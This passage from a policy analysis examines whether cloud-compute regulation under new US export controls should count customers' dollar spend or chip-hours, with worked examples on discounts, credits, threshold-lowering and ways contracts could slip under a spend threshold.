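Lawyers disagree or are unsure about several parts of the calculation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether a data centre must add up the access it gives to separate restricted customers. For example, two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would have about 6.3 million TPP apiece, well below the threshold, but 12.7 million together. If BIS counts them together, a provider with dozens of small Chinese customers could need a licence even though none of those customers could train a large model alone.

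The list of companies to include isn't settled either. Jones Day says the rule covers companies that are located or headquartered in listed countries, or controlled by people or companies there. The other firms mention only where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A US company's subsidiary in Shanghai might count under Jones Day's description but not under the others.

The rule also adds up a customer's access across "linked" data centres, which are connected by physical or digital networks and can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to find this definition hard to apply and advises them to document their method. Many clouds let customers move work between sites, so an operator that counted each building separately could underestimate a customer's access.

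The threshold is harder still to apply to indirect customers. The rule covers computing that an unrestricted company uses to train models for a company from a listed country, or to supply it with models. Suppose a Singaporean developer rents 2,000 H100s and uses 300 of them to train a model for a Chinese client. The whole cluster is far above the threshold, but the 300 chips are below it. The data centre's billing records would show only the total, so the data centre would have to ask the developer how many chips it used for the client.

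National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator later uses them to provide restricted access. An operator therefore has to keep a running count of chips across its customers, much as Egan and Heim proposed for operations, but this count falls when a customer gives chips back.

BIS also says an older rule requires a licence when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre. WilmerHale quotes the test as more than 50% of "total compute". A Chinese company using 510 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s would meet that test with about 8 million TPP, below the new threshold. If it used 1,000 of 10,000 H100s, it would exceed the new threshold with only a tenth of the data centre's capacity. The quoted wording doesn't specify whether the share is of installed chips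 or of hours of use, and the two measures could give different answers for a customer who rents many chips for short periods.

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume of compute power" to companies from listed countries must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the meaning ambiguous. The latter firm also points out that applying for a licence by the deadline isn't enough to continue. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, which would leave it about four weeks to clarify the term before the deadline.

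## How well spend sorts customers compared with other units

A dollar threshold identifies the heaviest users of computing only if they also have the largest bills. Suppose five customers of the same provider each run 1,000 H100s all year, on different payment terms. Each uses 8.76 million chip-hours, worth $35.0 million at an illustrative list price of $4 per chip-hour. The strict tier begins at $20 million a year, which buys 5 million chip-hours at list price.

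### Five customers with the same computing

The first of five customers pays list price, the second has a commitment at 45% off, and the third uses spot capacity at 60% off. The fourth is a startup that is charged list price, but credits from an investor cover its whole bill. The fifth pays a sixth of list price, the ratio in OpenAI's 2016 deal with Microsoft. The table also includes a video-streaming company that uses only 50 H100s but spends $30 million, almost all of it on storage and ordinary processors.

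Dollar figures are in millions. "Over" marks a customer above the threshold ($20 million, or 5 million chip-hours). "Billed before credits" is the year's billed cost without the credit rows. List-equivalent and standard-price spend count only AI chips. The reference price is $2.80 per H100-hour, SemiAnalysis's composite for March 2026.

| Customer | Cash paid | Billed before credits | List-equivalent spend | Standard-price spend | Chip-hours |
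|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $35.0 (over) | $35.0 (over) | $35.0 (over) | $24.5 (over) | 8.76 million (over) |
| 45% commitment discount | $19.3 | $19.3 | $35.0 (over) | $24.5 (over) | 8.76 million (over) |
| Spot at 60% off | $14.0 | $14.0 | $35.0 (over) | $24.5 (over) | 8.76 million (over) |
| Investor's credits | $0 | $35.0 (over) | $35.0 (over) | $24.5 (over) | 8.76 million (over) |
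| OpenAI's 2016 ratio | $5.8 | $5.8 | $35.0 (over) | $24.5 (over) | 8.76 million (over) |
| Streaming company | $30.0 (over) | $30.0 (over) | $1.8 | $1.2 | 0.44 million |

A threshold based on cash spending catches two of the six customers, including the streaming company, but misses four that each use 20 times as many H100s as the streaming company does. The customer with a commitment falls below the threshold by less than $1 million, and any discount above 43% would also put a customer like this below it. AWS's three-year plan for H100s is 57% below list price.

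Counting the bill before credits also puts the startup over the threshold. For the customer on OpenAI's ratio, the result depends on how the provider writes the bill. The table assumes a low hourly rate, but GeekWire described Microsoft's offer as $60 million in credits for $10 million and quoted an email in which Altman called the deal a "$50 million compute donation." With credits, the bill would show the usage at list price, and the customer would be over the threshold.

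List-equivalent spend, standard-price spend and chip-hours all sort the six customers correctly. However, the test is biased toward list-equivalent spend because all six use the same provider and so have the same list price.

Standard-price spend depends on the reference price. At $2.35, the middle of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts in March, each heavy user's spend would be $20.6 million. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, it would be $14.9 million, and all five would fall below the threshold. But a change in the reference price changes all five figures equally, so the regulator can correct for it by moving the threshold. No single adjustment can correct the cash column, where the same computing costs anywhere from nothing to $35.0 million.

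### False alarms from storage and ordinary processors

The streaming company is a false alarm. It would have to explain its business and owners to the provider even though it uses less than a tenth of the computing the strict tier is meant for. This is probably less harmful than missing a customer with 1,000 H100s, and a large established company can usually prove its identity easily. But false alarms take up reviewers' time. They could be common at a general-purpose cloud, though they should be rarer at a specialist such as CoreWeave.

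A provider could avoid most of them by counting only charges for AI chips. To do so, it would have to find the billing rows for machines with AI chips, which also list the machine-hours. Finding those rows is most of the work of counting chip-hours, and the dollar figure would still miss customers with large discounts.

### How far the threshold would have to fall

A regulator could try to catch the discounted customers by lowering the threshold. Suppose it wants to check everyone who uses at least V chip-hours, and effective prices range from p_min to p_max. A customer who uses V chip-hours spends at least p_min × V, so the threshold can't be higher than that. If k is the ratio of the highest price to the lowest, then:

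Highest safe threshold = p_min × V = (p_max × V) ÷ k

A regulator who starts from list price, as in the example, must therefore divide the threshold by k to be sure of missing no one. But a customer who pays the highest price then reaches the strict tier with only V ÷ k chip-hours.

The table applies the rule to V = 5 million chip-hours. Each row assumes that no customer gets cheaper terms than those named. The last column gives the estimated factor by which the lower threshold would increase the number of customers caught.

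| Cheapest terms | k | Threshold needed | H100s that reach it in a year at list price | Customers caught, compared with $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price for everyone | 1 | $20.0 million | 571 | 1 |
| 45% commitment discount | 1.8 | $11.0 million | 314 | 2.2 times |
| Spot at 60% off | 2.5 | $8.0 million | 228 | 3.3 times |
| OpenAI's 2016 ratio | 6 | $3.3 million | 95 | 10 times |
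| Bill fully covered by credits | no limit | $0 | 0 | everyone |

A customer who pays entirely with credits spends no cash, which makes k infinite, so any cash threshold above zero could miss that customer unless the provider adds the credits back. For a single threshold across the whole market, k also has to include price differences between providers. The highest H100 price in IntuitionLabs' survey was almost nine times the lowest, and allowing for that difference would mean catching about 17 times as many customers.

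The estimates in the last column depend on how spending varies between customers, which few providers publish. DigitalOcean, a cloud company popular with small developers, reported that at the end of 2025, customers who spent more than $100,000 a year brought in 28% of its revenue. Those above $500,000 brought in 17% and those above $1 million brought in 14%, so raising the threshold tenfold, from $100,000 to $1 million, halved the share of revenue above it.

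Many quantities with a few very large values roughly follow a power law. If customer spending does too, the number of customers who spend more than a threshold L is proportional to L^(−a), and the revenue from them is proportional to L^(1−a). If a tenfold rise in L halves that revenue, a is about 1.3. Customers above $500,000 would then account for 17% of revenue, which matches DigitalOcean's figure. Dividing the threshold by k would multiply the number of customers above it by k^1.3, or about 10 when k is 6.

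The estimate rests on one fairly small provider and extends its pattern from $1 million to $20 million. DigitalOcean also assigns customers to these groups by annualising a month's spending, so one busy month can put a customer in a higher group. The pattern is also changing. In the second quarter of 2026, DigitalOcean (2026) reported 9% more customers above $100,000 but 98% more revenue from them, so their average spending rose by about 80%. It also signed its first annual commitments of $100 million or more. If spending becomes more concentrated, lowering the threshold adds fewer customers. With an exponent of 1.1, dividing the threshold by six would include seven times as many customers.

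Even so, the extra customers might be a small share of the total. DigitalOcean has more than 680,000 customers and took in $281 million in revenue in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *DigitalOcean tops second quarter expectations amid surging AI demand* (2026). Customers above $100,000 a year accounted for 35% of revenue, or about $390 million at an annual rate. Since each spends more than $100,000, there can be at most about 3,900 of them, or 0.6% of all customers. A regulator willing to accept some unnecessary checks could set a low threshold without affecting most people who rent a server.

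If Egan and Heim are right that customers fall into two groups, lowering the threshold might catch almost no additional customers. A dollar threshold can separate the groups perfectly if the smallest user in the upper group uses more than k times as many chip-hours as the largest user in the lower group, where k is the ratio of the highest price per chip-hour to the lowest. If k is 6, a threshold could separate customers who use up to 100 H100s from those who use at least 1,000, whatever price in that range each customer pays.

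Specialist AI clouds have very large customers. Two customers accounted for 65% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to its quarterly report (CoreWeave (2026)), and no other customer reached 10%. But the report doesn't show how the remaining 35% divides among customers, so many could still be close to a threshold. DigitalOcean's three figures fit a smooth decline better than a gap, but DigitalOcean has few customers of the size Egan and Heim had in mind.

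### Lowering the bill without using less computing

So far, prices have differed for ordinary commercial reasons. If a law based its tiers on spending, customers and providers would also have a reason to set prices that keep the customer below the threshold. The customer would avoid the checks, and the provider would avoid having to do them. They could do this by rewriting the contract, without moving any work or falsifying a record of machine use.

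The simplest way to get under the threshold is to shift charges into other services. If the threshold counts only AI chips, the customer at list price could agree to pay $15 million for its H100s and $20 million for support and software. The total would stay the same, but spending on chips would be $5 million below the threshold. Counting the whole bill would prevent this, but the streaming company would again be a false alarm.

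Bundling could also take the computing outside the rule. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covers rented infrastructure on which customers run their own software. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, asked the department to explicitly exclude platform services, even when they include computing that the provider controls and manages. It argued that software the provider has already defined carries little risk. Under that wording, a provider might argue that a cluster rented with the provider's training tools is a platform. A threshold in chip-hours would have the same problem, because it would apply only to services the rule covers.

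A backdated rebate lowers the price after the customer has used the chips. At $35.0 million a year, the list-price customer passes $20 million in late July. If the provider agrees in December to take 45% off the whole year and refunds $15.8 million, the annual total falls back below $20 million, to $19.3 million. A regulator could prevent this by using a running total that ignores refunds, but some refunds are for computing the customer never received. CoreWeave's quarterly report mentions that contract prices may be reduced for late delivery and for credits owed when its service is unavailable. The regulator would need to know how many hours the customer received to tell such refunds from retroactive discounts.

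Customers can also pay partly in shares. The list-price customer could give the provider $16 million in shares and $19 million in cash. Providers can give shares to customers too, as in the OpenAI contract that CoreWeave (2025) announced. Nothing suggests that those companies wanted to disguise OpenAI's compute use, but a smaller private deal could use shares to do that.

AMD's warrant for OpenAI shows how hard such payments can be to trace. Purchases by approved third parties also count towards the shares OpenAI earns, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), which calls the warrant a "material inducement". One company could therefore pay full price for the chips while another received the shares, and the link would not appear in either company's payments. AMD later gave Meta a similar warrant for 160 million shares, according to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

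The shares are easy to value only if they trade on an exchange. AMD's warrant uses an average market price over five trading days. If the shares had no market price, AMD's board and OpenAI would jointly choose an independent appraiser. A startup that paid its provider in private shares would also need an appraisal, and both sides might prefer an appraiser whose valuation kept the customer below the threshold.

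Companies in the same group have the most freedom to set prices, because a low price only shifts money from one to the other. A cloud company could charge its own AI subsidiary $0.50 per chip-hour, or $4.4 million for 1,000 H100s for a year, at no loss to the group. The group's accounts wouldn't show the sale. CoreWeave, for example, says in its report that it eliminates transactions between its own companies when it combines their accounts, which is standard practice. Egan and Heim suggest that technology companies might also have to monitor and record their own use of AI chips. A threshold based on payments would help little with that, since there may be no payment.

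### The arm's-length price in tax law

A multinational can move profit to a low-tax country by having one subsidiary sell to another at an artificially low price. Most countries therefore tax related companies as if they had charged an arm's-length price, the price independent companies would have agreed on in similar circumstances. A regulator of cloud providers could likewise replace a suspicious price with a market price before applying the threshold.

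The most direct way to find an arm's-length price is to look at comparable sales between independent companies. US tax rules usually accept any price within the middle half of those sales. SemiAnalysis put the middle half of one-year H100 contract prices at $2.00 to $2.70 per GPU-hour in March 2026. At those prices, 1,000 H100s cost $17.5 million to $23.7 million a year, so a provider could defend a price on either side of the $20 million threshold.

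Another method adds a normal profit margin to the seller's cost. Microsoft's 2016 figures implied that supplying OpenAI cost about 42% of list value. At that ratio, 1,000 H100s for a year would cost the provider in the example $14.7 million, and the customer would cross the threshold only if the markup exceeded a third. The regulator and the provider would need to agree on the cost of chips, buildings and electricity, and how quickly the chips lose value.

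Either method would take a lot of work. Most large contracts are private, so comparable sales are hard to find. Contract prices rose 38% in five months in 2025 and 2026, so a comparison would also have to match the contract's date and length. Tax disputes over such prices can take years, but a provider has to choose a tier before a large project starts. Tax rules apply mainly to companies under common control, so a regulator that copied them would often leave out a cloud company that owned 10% of an AI developer, as well as independent companies that made side payments.

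A more basic objection to using an arm's-length price is that the regulator must multiply it by the customer's chip-hours. A regulator who only wants to rank customers by computing could stop at the chip-hours. A tax authority needs the result in money because it taxes profit. If the regulator also needs a dollar figure, standard-price spend gives one without a separate inquiry into each contract.

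### The case for keeping spend

Spend can help sort customers before they use any compute, an advantage that a test on completed usage doesn't capture. Before a customer signs a contract, there are no chip-hours to count, but there may be a proposed budget. Egan and Heim expect orders in the tens of millions of dollars to go through sales staff, and providers may already check that such customers can pay. CoreWeave earned 98% of its revenue from committed contracts in the first quarter of 2026, so it can learn the size of almost all its business in advance.

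Contracts give less warning at a provider with many small customers. At the end of 2025, DigitalOcean expected to earn $73 million over the next year from contracts already signed, which was less than a tenth of its annual revenue.

Large orders also usually specify the hardware. When Musk approached Microsoft about the *Dota 2* project in 2017, OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips, according to GeekWire. Altman stated his $300 million request "at Azure list prices" in an email quoted by Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI's early work*. Both figures described the size of the project while the discount was still being negotiated, so Microsoft couldn't have used what OpenAI would pay to judge how much computing was involved.

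Budgets are more useful when a customer commits to spending a set amount without choosing hardware. Dividing that amount by the lowest price available to the customer gives the most chip-hours the customer could buy. In the example, $8 million buys 2 million chip-hours at list price but 5 million on spot terms, which is enough to reach the strict tier. The provider knows which terms it has offered, so it can apply the factor-k rule to each customer separately.

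Spend may be easier to report than machine use for a small provider that keeps good invoices but poor usage records, especially if it charges a flat monthly fee. But even a provider with no usage records knows how many chips it has. One with 200 H100s can supply at most 1.75 million chip-hours a year, so no customer could reach 5 million chip-hours there, whatever it paid. A customer could still spread 1,000 H100s across five such providers. Adding up the chips each provider assigned to that customer would give 1,000 whatever the price. Adding up the bills would not reliably reveal the customer's total use, because at $2 to $4 per chip-hour a year's bills could come to anything from $17.5 million to $35.0 million.

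Compute use is harder to measure when customers buy through a reseller. BSA told the Commerce Department that providers can't see into a reseller's systems, so the original provider may know only the reseller's total. If the reseller keeps only invoices, spending may be the only figure that exists for each customer, though the original provider's count of chip-hours still gives an upper limit on their combined use.

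For services that charge by the token or for finished software, spend may be the only measure the customer and provider share. It also lets a regulator cover every cloud product with one threshold. But the amount of computing a dollar of tokens buys varies widely by model, and the strict tier doesn't need to cover services that can't train models. For services that do train models, the provider runs the machines, so it can measure the computing even if the customer's bill doesn't show it.

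A more general defence of spend is that the technical units are imprecise too. The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue in *Beyond FLOPs* that any threshold set in computing operations will miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing. They cite Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models trained on more than six times as many tokens. For models of equal size, that is roughly a sixfold difference in computing, as large as the gap between the list price and what OpenAI paid in 2016. Regulators who accept an error of that size in a threshold based on operations could perhaps accept it in one based on spend.

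But the errors multiply, so a developer who needed a sixth of the computing and paid a sixth of the price would spend one thirty-sixth as much as a competitor with an equally capable model. The price error is also much easier to create on purpose, because a developer can agree to a lower invoice without doing the research needed to make training six times more efficient. BSA, whose members include companies that would have to apply the threshold, conceded that a compute threshold would make both kinds of mistake but still preferred one of 10^26 operations. However, it wanted foreign customers to report their own use and providers only to check that they had done so.

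Banks and outside auditors may see payments but not machines, so their evidence is independent of the provider's usage records. A bank could notice large payments to a cloud company that had never registered with the regulator. But it would miss credits and free computing within a corporate group, and payments might come long before the computing. CoreWeave, for example, began 2026 with $8.2 billion in deferred revenue, which is money billed or received for services it hasn't yet supplied, and less than 4% of it became revenue in the first quarter.

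Financial regulations can also set thresholds in technical units. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, in force since January 2025, bans certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals above 10^23. An investor therefore has to find out how much computing the Chinese company used. An auditor of a cloud provider would have an easier task, because the provider's billing records normally contain the chip-hours.
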